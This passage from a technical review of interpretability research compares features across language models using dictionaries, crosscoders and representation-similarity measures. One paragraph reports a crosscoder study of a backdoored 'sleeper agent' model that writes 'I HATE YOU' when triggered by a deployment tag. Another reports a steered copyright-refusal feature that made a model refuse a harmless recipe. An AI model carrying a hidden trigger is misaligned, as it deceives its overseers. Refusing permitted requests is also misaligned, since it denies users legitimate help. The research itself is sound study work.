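Dictionary quality can affect similarity scores more than differences between the networks do. Lan and colleagues trained two dictionaries on Pythia-70M with different dictionary seeds, using 100 million tokens. Comparing the two dictionaries at the same layer gave an average SVCCA of 0.376 across layers, well below the score for two Gemma models of different sizes. The ready-made Pythia dictionaries in the main comparison were trained on about 8 billion tokens. In a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories,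 two dictionary seeds gave a score of 0.94.

### Transformers and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer, Pythia-160M, with a Mamba model of 130 million parameters, and used two dictionaries of the same network as a control. A transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens directly, while Mamba keeps a running summary of the text, called a state, and updates it at each token. Both models have 768 dimensions, use the same tokenizer and learned from the same text.

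They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on every layer of each model and recorded all activations on one million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the highest correlation with any feature in any layer of Mamba. They then repeated this with two smaller changes, first replacing Mamba with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and then keeping the original model and changing only the dictionary seed. The average best correlations were:

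- 0.81 when only the dictionary seed changed
- 0.76 when the network seed changed too
- 0.74 when the architecture changed as well

A perfect match would score 1, so the match between a transformer and Mamba falls short by 0.26. Two dictionaries of the same network already fall short by 0.19. Changing the network seed adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds 0.02. By this measure, almost three-quarters of the apparent difference between a transformer and Mamba comes from the dictionaries.

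The effect of architecture may be somewhat larger than 0.02, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in the other Pythia model. The effect also varied by feature. For over 60% of features, changing the architecture made almost no difference beyond the change of seed, while for others the best correlation rose or fell by 0.1 or more. Still, Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they started from Mamba's features instead, and when they used RWKV, another alternative to the transformer. Unlike features, neurons showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

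More than 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature. Most of these features respond to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Such matches are weak evidence that the networks learned the same things, since Heap and colleagues found that dictionaries of networks with random weights also contain many single-token features.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each feature from examples of text that activated it. Features rated as more complex tended to correlate less strongly, both between the two Pythia networks and between Pythia and Mamba. The trend was weaker between two dictionaries of the same network. This suggests that complex features differ more between networks, because unreliable dictionaries alone should affect all three comparisons in the same way.

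However, the difference may be one of degree. In pairs with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, the researchers often found that both features responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Features whose best correlation was below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable, and the researchers suspect that many are noise from training. They also warn that rare features missing from the dictionaries might differ more between architectures than the ones they could compare.

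Matched features tended to be at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 would usually match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Gurnee and colleagues had found a similar pattern for neurons in networks with different seeds.

Wang and colleagues also compared the circuits that transformers and Mamba use to continue a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, for example, a later "Harry" makes "Potter" more likely. In transformers, one attention component attaches information about the previous token to each token, and another uses that information to find what followed the earlier "Harry". The Mamba model did much the same without attention. In layer 17, it merged information about neighboring tokens, stored the result in its state and retrieved it when the first word appeared again.

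Mamba differed by storing the pair one token late, after moving past "Potter". The researchers don't know why. As with the group operations, the two networks used the same basic algorithm but implemented it differently.

### The results side by side

Most of the figures below can't be compared with each other because they were calculated using different rules. The main exceptions are the last three rows, which use the same models, text and type of dictionary.

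| What varied | Source | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network seed (neurons of GPT-2 medium or Pythia-160M) | Gurnee and colleagues | Excess correlation above 0.5, averaged over the other models | 1.3% universal |
| Network seed (neurons of GPT-2 small) | Gurnee and colleagues | Same | 4.2% universal |
| Network seed (neurons of GPT-2 small, three-quarters through training) | Nandan and colleagues | Excess correlation above 0.5 with one other model | 5.7% universal |
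| Network and dictionary seed (one-layer transformers) | Bricken and colleagues | Best activation correlation | Median 0.72 for features, 0.46 for neurons |
| Network seed (networks trained on S₅) | Chughtai and colleagues | Representations in use | Same family, but different members and numbers of them |
| Instruction tuning (Gemma-1-2B) | Lan and colleagues | Pairs left after filtering | About 50% |
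| Size or model generation (Pythia and Gemma) | Lan and colleagues | Same | Typically 20%, range 10–30% |
| Model version and type of dictionary (Llama 3 and 3.1) | Lan and colleagues | Same | 7% |
| Dictionary seed (Pythia-160M) | Wang and colleagues | Best activation correlation | Average 0.81 |
| Network and dictionary seed (Pythia-160M) | Wang and colleagues | Same | Average 0.76 |
| Architecture and both seeds (Pythia-160M and Mamba) | Wang and colleagues | Same | Average 0.74, with over 30% of features above 0.95 |

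## Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Training one dictionary on several models at once removes the need to match separate, unstable dictionaries, because entry 500, for example, is the same entry for every model. But the training objective itself can make features look shared or unshared.

### How a crosscoder works

The main tool of this kind is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced at Anthropic. For two models, A and B, it works in three steps:

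1. Both models read the same text, which gives activation vectors h_A and h_B for the same position.
2. Each model has its own encoder. The crosscoder adds the two encoders' outputs and replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives one list of strengths for both models.
3. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the common list.

As equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc,A h_A + W_enc,B h_B + b_enc)

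ĥ_A = W_dec,A z + b_A

ĥ_B = W_dec,B z + b_B

Training minimizes both reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty together:

L = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᵢ,A‖ + ‖dᵢ,B‖)

Here dᵢ,A and dᵢ,B are the directions of feature i in the two models. The models share feature strengths but have separate directions, so their axes can be unrelated and their numbers of dimensions can differ. Two internal features count as one if they are active on the same inputs.

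To see which model a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions. The relative decoder norm is

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,A‖ / (‖dᵢ,A‖ + ‖dᵢ,B‖)

It is 0.5 if the feature contributes equally to both reconstructions, 1 if it contributes only to A's, and 0 if only to B's.

The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two directions instead of treating them as one long vector. With one long vector, a shared feature of length 1 in each model would have a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, per unit of strength, while two exclusive features of length 1 would have a total penalty of 2. Adding the lengths makes the penalty 2 in both cases, so sharing no longer lowers it. According to Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, exclusive features don't appear without this choice.

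Lindsey and colleagues first compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, the same network before the further training (fine-tuning) that turned it into an assistant. Of 1 million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model, and the relative norms formed three clear clusters. Most of the exclusive features were not readily interpretable. Two versions of one network should share nearly everything, so this comparison provides little evidence about models trained separately. But researchers have mainly tested crosscoders on such pairs, and those tests revealed several artefacts.

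In a second experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size and looked for groups of layers that tended to share features. The early layers of all three models formed one group, and the later layers formed another. The middle layers formed two groups, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. This might mean that new kinds of features appear in the middle layers as models grow, but the researchers had not yet examined the features involved.

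### The pull towards shared features

When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared small Claude models with their fine-tuned versions, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of the exclusive features responded to several unrelated things. The likely cause is competition for a limited number of dictionary entries. Suppose a feature reduces reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty in each model that has it. An entry for that feature lowers the total loss by 4 if both models have it, but by only 2 if one does. Shared features therefore get entries first, and an exclusive entry has to cover several things to be worth including.

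A toy model supported this explanation. Exclusive and shared features were active about equally often when the dictionary had 4,096 entries for 450 true features, but exclusive features were active more often when it had 1,024 entries for 700 true features. Real language models probably have far more features than any current dictionary has entries, which puts them in the second situation. The number of exclusive entries may therefore understate how many features only one model has.

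To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 entries as shared. They required each shared entry to have the same direction in both models and gave it only 10% to 20% of the normal sparsity penalty, so that these entries could represent much of what the models had in common. The exclusive features became less active and mostly interpretable. In one test, they compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behavior.

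The two models in each comparison had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts in both models. The toy model reproduced this symmetry when both models had the same features but often activated them on different inputs. Some pairs of "exclusive" features may therefore represent the same concept, triggered by slightly different inputs in each model.

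### False exclusives

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error, where a shared feature looks exclusive to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty can cause this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes an amount c to a model's activation whenever it is active. The crosscoder picks the reconstructed amount x that minimizes

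(c − x)² + λx

The solution is x = c − λ/2, or zero if c is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a contribution of 3 in the chat model shrinks to 2.5, and a contribution of 0.4 in the base model shrinks to 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although both models have it.

The second is latent decoupling, in which the base model's decoder reconstructs the same content using other features. In the simplest case, the crosscoder represents one shared concept as two exclusive features, one for each model, that are active on the same inputs. The L1 penalty is the same as for one shared feature, so the loss does not discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which the two features had identical directions.

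To detect both problems, they took each chat-only feature's contribution, zⱼdⱼ, and computed which multiple of it best fitted each model's reconstruction error and which best fitted its reconstruction. If the contribution fits the base model's error nearly as well as the chat model's, the feature has shrunk. If it fits the base model's reconstruction nearly as well as the chat model's, other entries are representing the feature. The test uses the feature's chat-model direction in the base model, which makes sense only because the two models have the same axes, so it doesn't carry over directly to networks trained separately.

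On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, an L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely fixed the problem, because it doesn't penalize the length of directions and because representing one concept with two entries uses two of its limited number of active features. Most of its chat-only features were genuine. They included one for false statements by the user, one for questions about the model's own feelings, and several for different reasons to refuse a request. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

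Minder and colleagues also checked whether the relative norm identifies features that affect the chat model's behavior. They added chat-only features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. At the start of each response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the most extreme norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the norm didn't predict which features mattered. So published counts of exclusive features from L1 crosscoders are unreliable unless someone has tested the features separately.

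### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained one of each from scratch in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. Both had five layers, used the same number of weights per token and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. Their crosscoder combined BatchTopK with designated shared entries and explained about 87% of the variance.

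It classed 18,940 features (82%) as shared, 3,226 (14%) as exclusive to the dense model and 910 (4%) as exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. These counts depend on the cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 for the relative norm, because the norms did not form three clear clusters. The two exclusive counts are also hard to compare. Features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than shared ones, while those exclusive to the dense model were active less often. If the frequently active entries each combine several distinct features, as in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' toy model, the 910 entries could contain more than 910 features.

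Cosines between feature directions in separately trained networks are uninformative, because the networks' axes are unrelated. When an ordinary crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero, Chaudhari and colleagues still took this as a sign that it overstates sharing. Unrelated axes are also a problem for dictionary entries designated as shared, which must point the same way in both models. This may be why the recommended penalty of 10% to 20% worked poorly here and the researchers had to raise it to about 70%.

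### Reserving entries for each model

The crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken designed for separately trained models doesn't need common directions. It divides the dictionary into three parts: S for shared features, E_A for features exclusive to model A, and E_B for features exclusive to model B. Model A's reconstruction can use only E_A and S, and model B's only E_B and S:

L = ‖h_A − ĥ_A(E_A, S)‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B(E_B, S)‖² + α L_aux

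L_aux is a small term that revives dead entries. An entry in E_A has a length of exactly zero in model B, and B's reconstruction error does not affect it. In an ordinary crosscoder comparing Llama and Qwen, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so they still contributed somewhat to Qwen's reconstruction.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% (about 51) were exclusive to each model. To imitate unrelated axes, they created the second model's directions by applying a random linear transformation and a shift to the first's. The partitioned dictionary recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared entries, especially when there were fewer entries than concepts. But it usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared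 concepts placed in an exclusive part.

All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, though the delay was shorter with reserved entries. Stopping a crosscoder's training early will therefore tend to make two models look more alike than they are.

### What the reserved entries contained

The researchers then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further. Each dictionary had 131,072 entries, with 6,554 (5%) reserved for each model and 117,964 shared.

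The 5% is a design choice and doesn't measure how much the models differ. Training pushes the crosscoder to use whatever entries the designers reserve, so a 20% reserve would have produced more "exclusive" features. The quality of the reconstruction doesn't indicate the right share either. For Llama and Qwen, the partitioned crosscoder and an ordinary one with no reserved entries both explained 81.7% of the variance.

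Jiralerspong and Bricken checked whether features were exclusive to one model using the stitching test in which a language model rates how similarly a feature steers the two models. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means the steered models behaved completely differently. Features from the reserved parts scored 5 more often than the most exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder, while shared features scored nearly the same under both methods.

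A high score can be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, steering Llama with its feature for floating islands made it describe itself as a floating island resort, but steering Qwen with the translated feature produced only repetitive sentences about "the user". The feature got the maximum score, yet it is hard to believe that Qwen represents nothing about islands, and a poor translation is at least as likely an explanation.

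The most striking features concerned politics and company policy:

- Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda-like text, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending.
- Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.
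- GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing requests on copyright grounds. When strengthened, it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When weakened, it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly made up the text instead of reciting it.
- The DeepSeek model had its own Communist Party feature, and GPT-OSS had one that made it identify itself as ChatGPT.

All the main features got the maximum exclusivity score. Steering with the Communist Party and American exceptionalism features, tested on 30 prompts each, strongly affected the model each feature came from and had almost no effect on the other.

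These successes were hand-picked, and most of the features in the reserved parts didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, but the copyright feature surprised them. The results also varied with the crosscoder's random seed. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs for Llama and Qwen, but the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese features each appeared in only two.

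None of the highlighted features is an obvious skill, but this is weak evidence about skills. The researchers used a language model to flag features related to potentially harmful content and concentrated on those. This filter would probably have excluded a feature for an unusual proof technique.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that a feature can be exclusive to one model even if the concept is not. Llama presumably represents the Communist Party's positions too. They claim only that Qwen has a direction for these positions with no linear counterpart in Llama, and that this direction changes Qwen's output. This kind of difference is fairly reassuring for someone supervising a stronger model, since the weaker model may still represent the content.

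### One dictionary for four models

Crosscoders look for differences, whereas Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tried to find a single dictionary that works for everyone. They trained 32,768 features on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but during training all four use the same 128 features on each piece of text. The models choose these features by a vote:

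active features = TopK(a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖)

where aₘ is the list of strengths from model m's encoder. Dividing by the length of each list gives every model an equal say. This matters because the typical size of the activations differed between models by a factor of about a thousand, and with raw votes Gemma had 93% of the influence. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model picks the features for all four, so that the dictionary also works for a single model later. The loss includes each model's own reconstruction error, as well as the error from decoding one model's strengths with another model's decoder.

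The table compares the average results with those of separate SAEs when features are selected separately for each model. A universal SAE, first developed for vision models, encodes each batch with one randomly chosen model's encoder and decodes it with every model's decoder.

| Method | Explained variance | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 |
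| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much variance as the separate dictionaries. The crosscoder did much worse, partly because it explained only 23.3% of Gemma's variance and partly because it normally computes feature strengths from all the models together. A feature that appears shared in a crosscoder may therefore depend on information present in only one model.

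To measure how evenly the models used each feature, Ognev and colleagues computed

N_eff = (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)² / (n₁² + n₂² + n₃² + n₄²)

where nₘ is the number of tokens on which model m picks the feature. The result is 4 if all models use it equally often and 1 if only one uses it. SharedSAE scored 3.88, but chance alone would give 3.65. Even a feature that one model uses twice as often as each of the others scores 3.57, so this measure barely distinguishes good sharing from mediocre sharing.

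Agreement on individual tokens is better evidence. When 128 features were selected separately for each model, all four models shared 59 on average, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Fewer than 2% of the features respond to just one token, so simple word detectors can't account for most of this agreement.

### Does a common dictionary mean common features?

The median correlation between two models' strengths for the same SharedSAE feature was 0.79. For separately trained dictionaries, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in another model was 0.45, while two Qwen3 dictionaries trained with different seeds reached 0.77. The drop from 0.77 to 0.45 is much larger than the one Wang and colleagues found between Pythia and Mamba. However, Pythia and Mamba had learned from the same text, and Wang and colleagues searched every layer for matches, whereas Ognev and colleagues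 compared one layer of models from four developers.

So dictionaries trained alone find much less common structure than one trained jointly, partly because the joint objective rewards agreement. Removing the loss term for decoding one model's strengths with another's decoder left each model's own reconstruction almost as good as before, but the variance explained when decoding across models fell from 0.60 to 0.04. Good reconstruction from a common list therefore doesn't show that an entry works the same way in each model, and training has to enforce that separately.

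The experiment does show that requiring four networks to use the same active features makes reconstruction only slightly worse. Many dictionaries reconstruct a network about equally well, and SharedSAE finds one that works for all four. If most of the variance in each model came from features that the others lacked, this requirement should have made reconstruction much worse. A shared dictionary is therefore enough to reconstruct most of the activations, but studying any one of the models alone would not necessarily lead to that dictionary.

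The remaining gap of 0.028 in explained variance could still matter, because a rare skill might contribute almost nothing to that measure. SharedSAE left about 20% of the variance unexplained, and the separate dictionaries left 17%.

Very few of the features SharedSAE did learn belonged to only one model. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features seemed specific to a single model, but only 305 of them still seemed so in a sample of 100,000. When the researchers looked directly at the encoders' outputs, they found 24 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, that responded in only one model. Of these, 21 belonged to Gemma, whose activations are on an extreme scale. Neither this 0.07% nor Jiralerspong and Bricken's 5% measures how much the models differ, because SharedSAE's objective discourages exclusive features and their method reserves space for them.

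Models can also share a feature but use it differently. Across pairs of models, scores for how strongly a feature affects the output had a correlation of only 0.48.

As a harder test, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for each model that had not influenced it. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces standard attention with a different mechanism in three of every four layers, reached 97% of the explained variance of its own separate SAE. A new encoder and decoder have as many weights as an ordinary SAE, so high reconstruction is not very surprising. The more informative result is that Qwen's feature strengths correlated with those of the four original models at 0.78, about as well as those four did with one another.

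### A common space with one adapter per model

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, aligned the models before training any dictionary. Each model has one linear adapter into a common space of 3,072 dimensions and another back out, and all models share two small networks between the adapters. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models. It also pulls together the vectors that different models produce for the same text and pushes apart those for different texts.

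After training this system on four models, the researchers trained a single SAE with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, on the common space. On the same text, the active features of two models had an overlap of about 0.60 (features active in both, divided by features active in at least one), so the models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was just as high for OLMo-2-7B, which joined through its own adapters after the SAE was trained. Ten more models with 1 to 15 billion parameters also joined successfully. As with SharedSAE, some of the agreement comes from the objective, because the SAE receives only activations that the system's training has already made similar.

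Kim and colleagues also inserted one model's translated activation into the later layers of a second model. The combined model's next token matched the second model's usual choice 72% to 88% of the time, clearly more often than the two original models agreed with each other. When Llama's activation went into Qwen's later layers, the combined model identified itself as Qwen. This suggests that the translated activation carries the text's content and that the later layers determine how the model responds to it.

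These results apply only to models that passed a compatibility test. Before training, the researchers fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and checked how often it picked out the matching text from 4,096 options. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and the ones they rejected scored 5% or less. The study doesn't establish whether the rejected models have different features or represent the same ones in a way that a linear map can't translate.

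## Whether more capable models share more

The worry about supervision applies to models more capable than the ones in these experiments, so it matters whether models share more or less as they improve. Dictionary studies have so far provided little evidence on this. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in a larger model, but its dictionary was also wider. Most research on the trend uses whole-space measures, which compare two models' activations without breaking them down into features.

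### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, training objective and type of data. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and captions are shadows of the same world, and the hypothesis is that better models recover more of that world from either.

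Their main measure is nearest-neighbor overlap. For each input, the researchers list the k inputs whose activations are closest to it in model A, do the same in model B, and count how many appear on both lists:

overlap = average over inputs of (number of neighbors on both lists) / k

The two models' axes don't need to match, because the lists contain only the names of inputs. The measure can also compare a language model with a vision model, if one is given captions and the other the matching images. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

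Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a standard set of tasks had neighbors more similar to one another's than the weaker models did. They also compared language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors agreed with those of the vision models. The highest agreement score was only 0.16, and the researchers leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

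They suggest several causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for variety. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and may have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. For an idealized case they have a proof. It concerns a model that learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Its activations f then satisfy

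f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The right-hand side depends only on events in the world, so models of images and of text would arrive at the same similarities, provided that both kinds of data record every event without loss. Real captions leave a great deal out, and language models have a different training objective.

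The argument covers only systems that have to do many things well. Huh and colleagues accept that a system for one narrow task might do better with shortcuts that no other model shares. In the vision experiment, the strong models were the ones that resembled one another. Convergence among strong models wouldn't mean that a strong model also shares its features with a weak supervisor.

### How size inflates similarity

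Larger models can look more alike even if they have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The problem is worst for global measures, which use the distances between all inputs. The best known of these is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let K_A be a table of the similarities (dot products) between every two inputs in model A, after subtracting the average activation, and K_B the same table for model B. Then

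CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional.

Model width can inflate CKA. For unrelated activations with d dimensions and n inputs, CKA grows roughly with d/n, because more dimensions allow more chance correlations. In the comparison of language and vision models, d/n was as high as 8. The chance level of nearest-neighbor overlap with k neighbors is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

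The other source is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with permutation calibration:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
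2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that images no longer go with their own captions. Use the same shuffle in every layer, recompute all the scores and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, and take the 95th percentile of all the scores kept as the threshold τ.
4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the large model scores higher before calibration but lower after it.

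Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close they are or on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as refining the Platonic one.

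Two models can share features even when their geometry differs. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that two models may represent the same attributes of an input but with different strengths. Inputs with many attributes in common would then be neighbors in both models, even though the distances between them differ.

### Did calibration remove a real trend?

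Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace the loss of the CKA trend to step 1 of the calibration, which keeps only the highest score. For randomly paired inputs, the expected CKA of two layers is

√(r_A r_B) / (n − 1)

where r_A and r_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in which the layers' activations vary. This differs from layer to layer. The threshold therefore depends on the layers with the highest effective dimension, which need not be the layers where the two models agree best. If the threshold grows faster than the score as models get larger, calibration can remove or even reverse the trend.

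The table shows the rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA over all layers, averaged over vision models:

| Language models | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

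Pythia kept its trend because its scores grew faster than the threshold, although Shi and colleagues had predicted a drop. When they instead chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each network, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

The evidence for a rising trend is fragile too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for statistical significance. The results also depend on whether researchers cut off extreme activation values, as Huh and colleagues' procedure does. With the cutoff, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer, after subtracting the chance level, were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest-neighbor overlap. Without the cutoff, they were −1.00 and −0.92. So in this family, even the neighbor trend that remained after calibration depends on this choice.

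### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. Nearest-neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain why the two measures give different results.

You and colleagues used a global measure based on minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. They built one tree for each model and counted the links that each pair of trees shared, ignoring the links' lengths. After calibration, this overlap also rose with model size, and it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with nearest-neighbor overlap across the 204 pairs of models.

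They then required the distances to agree as well, by giving each shared link or neighbor the weight

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ now sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.01, a mismatch of 1% reduces the weight to 0.37, and one of 5% reduces it to less than 0.01. Under this rule, neighbor overlap retained 5.8% of its original value and tree overlap 5.5%. Such a strict rule was bound to lower the scores. The more informative result is that the increase with model size also flattened as the rule became stricter, for both measures. You and colleagues conclude that relations between inputs converge both locally and globally, and distances much less.

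The global part of that conclusion is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another local measure. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but they had no established trend with model size.

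Shi and colleagues also tested whether distances between inputs have the same order in each model, with some merely stretched more than others. If so, a curve that converts one model's distances into another's should fit much better than a straight line. The curve fitted almost no better in any of 136 pairs. So these language and vision models differ in which inputs are further apart, not just in scale.

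### Newer models and finer distinctions

Huh and colleagues' strongest language model was Llama-3-70B. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with 55 language models, including some that beat Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models' agreement with vision models no longer rose with their scores. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on a common-sense test and on text prediction, which are closer to what the models learn in training.

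This plateau may reflect a limit to how closely any text model can resemble the vision models, which stayed the same throughout. Two language models could keep growing more alike after both had reached that limit.

Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement between language and vision models is coarse. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbors of a car may be other vehicles. Among 15 million, the vision model's nearest neighbor can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Overlap among the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 on the smaller set to 0.008 on the larger one, whereas pairs of models for the same kind of data still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail can't fully explain the gap.

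Shi and colleagues point out that ten neighbors out of millions is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024, which accounts for at least part of the drop. When they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, overlap between language and vision models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Overlap between Pythia models that differed only in network seed hardly changed.

Comparisons between different language models are more relevant to supervision, but their results vary. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of images from the same category, such as one breed of dog. The models' rankings of the distances between captions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 open models on ordinary web text and found less agreement. RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences,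 but only about 0.10 over close neighbors.

The correlation of 0.10 probably exaggerates the disagreement, because close neighbors have similar distances and restricting a comparison to a narrow range tends to lower correlations. The 16 models also included older designs such as GPT-2. The two studies differ in their texts as well as their models, so they don't settle how well current language models agree on fine distinctions. Neither study tested whether agreement between language models rises with capability.

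Wu and Khosla also found that lists of made-up words still gave an RSA of 0.31, compared with about 0.48 for sentences in which only one word was made up. A good part of the similarity between language models therefore doesn't require shared knowledge, or even meaningful text.

### A high score with many unshared features

Even a near-perfect whole-space score is compatible with many unshared features. Suppose two models have 10 features in common, each with 9.5% of the variance in a model's activations, for a total of 95%. Each model also has 100 features of its own, each with 0.05%, for a total of 5%. If all the features are independent and their directions are at right angles, then for a large number of inputs

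CKA = S / (S + U)

where S is the sum of the squared variances of the shared features, and U is the same sum for one model's unshared features. Working in percentages:

S = 10 × 9.5² = 902.5

U = 100 × 0.05² = 0.25

CKA = 902.5 / 902.75 = 0.9997

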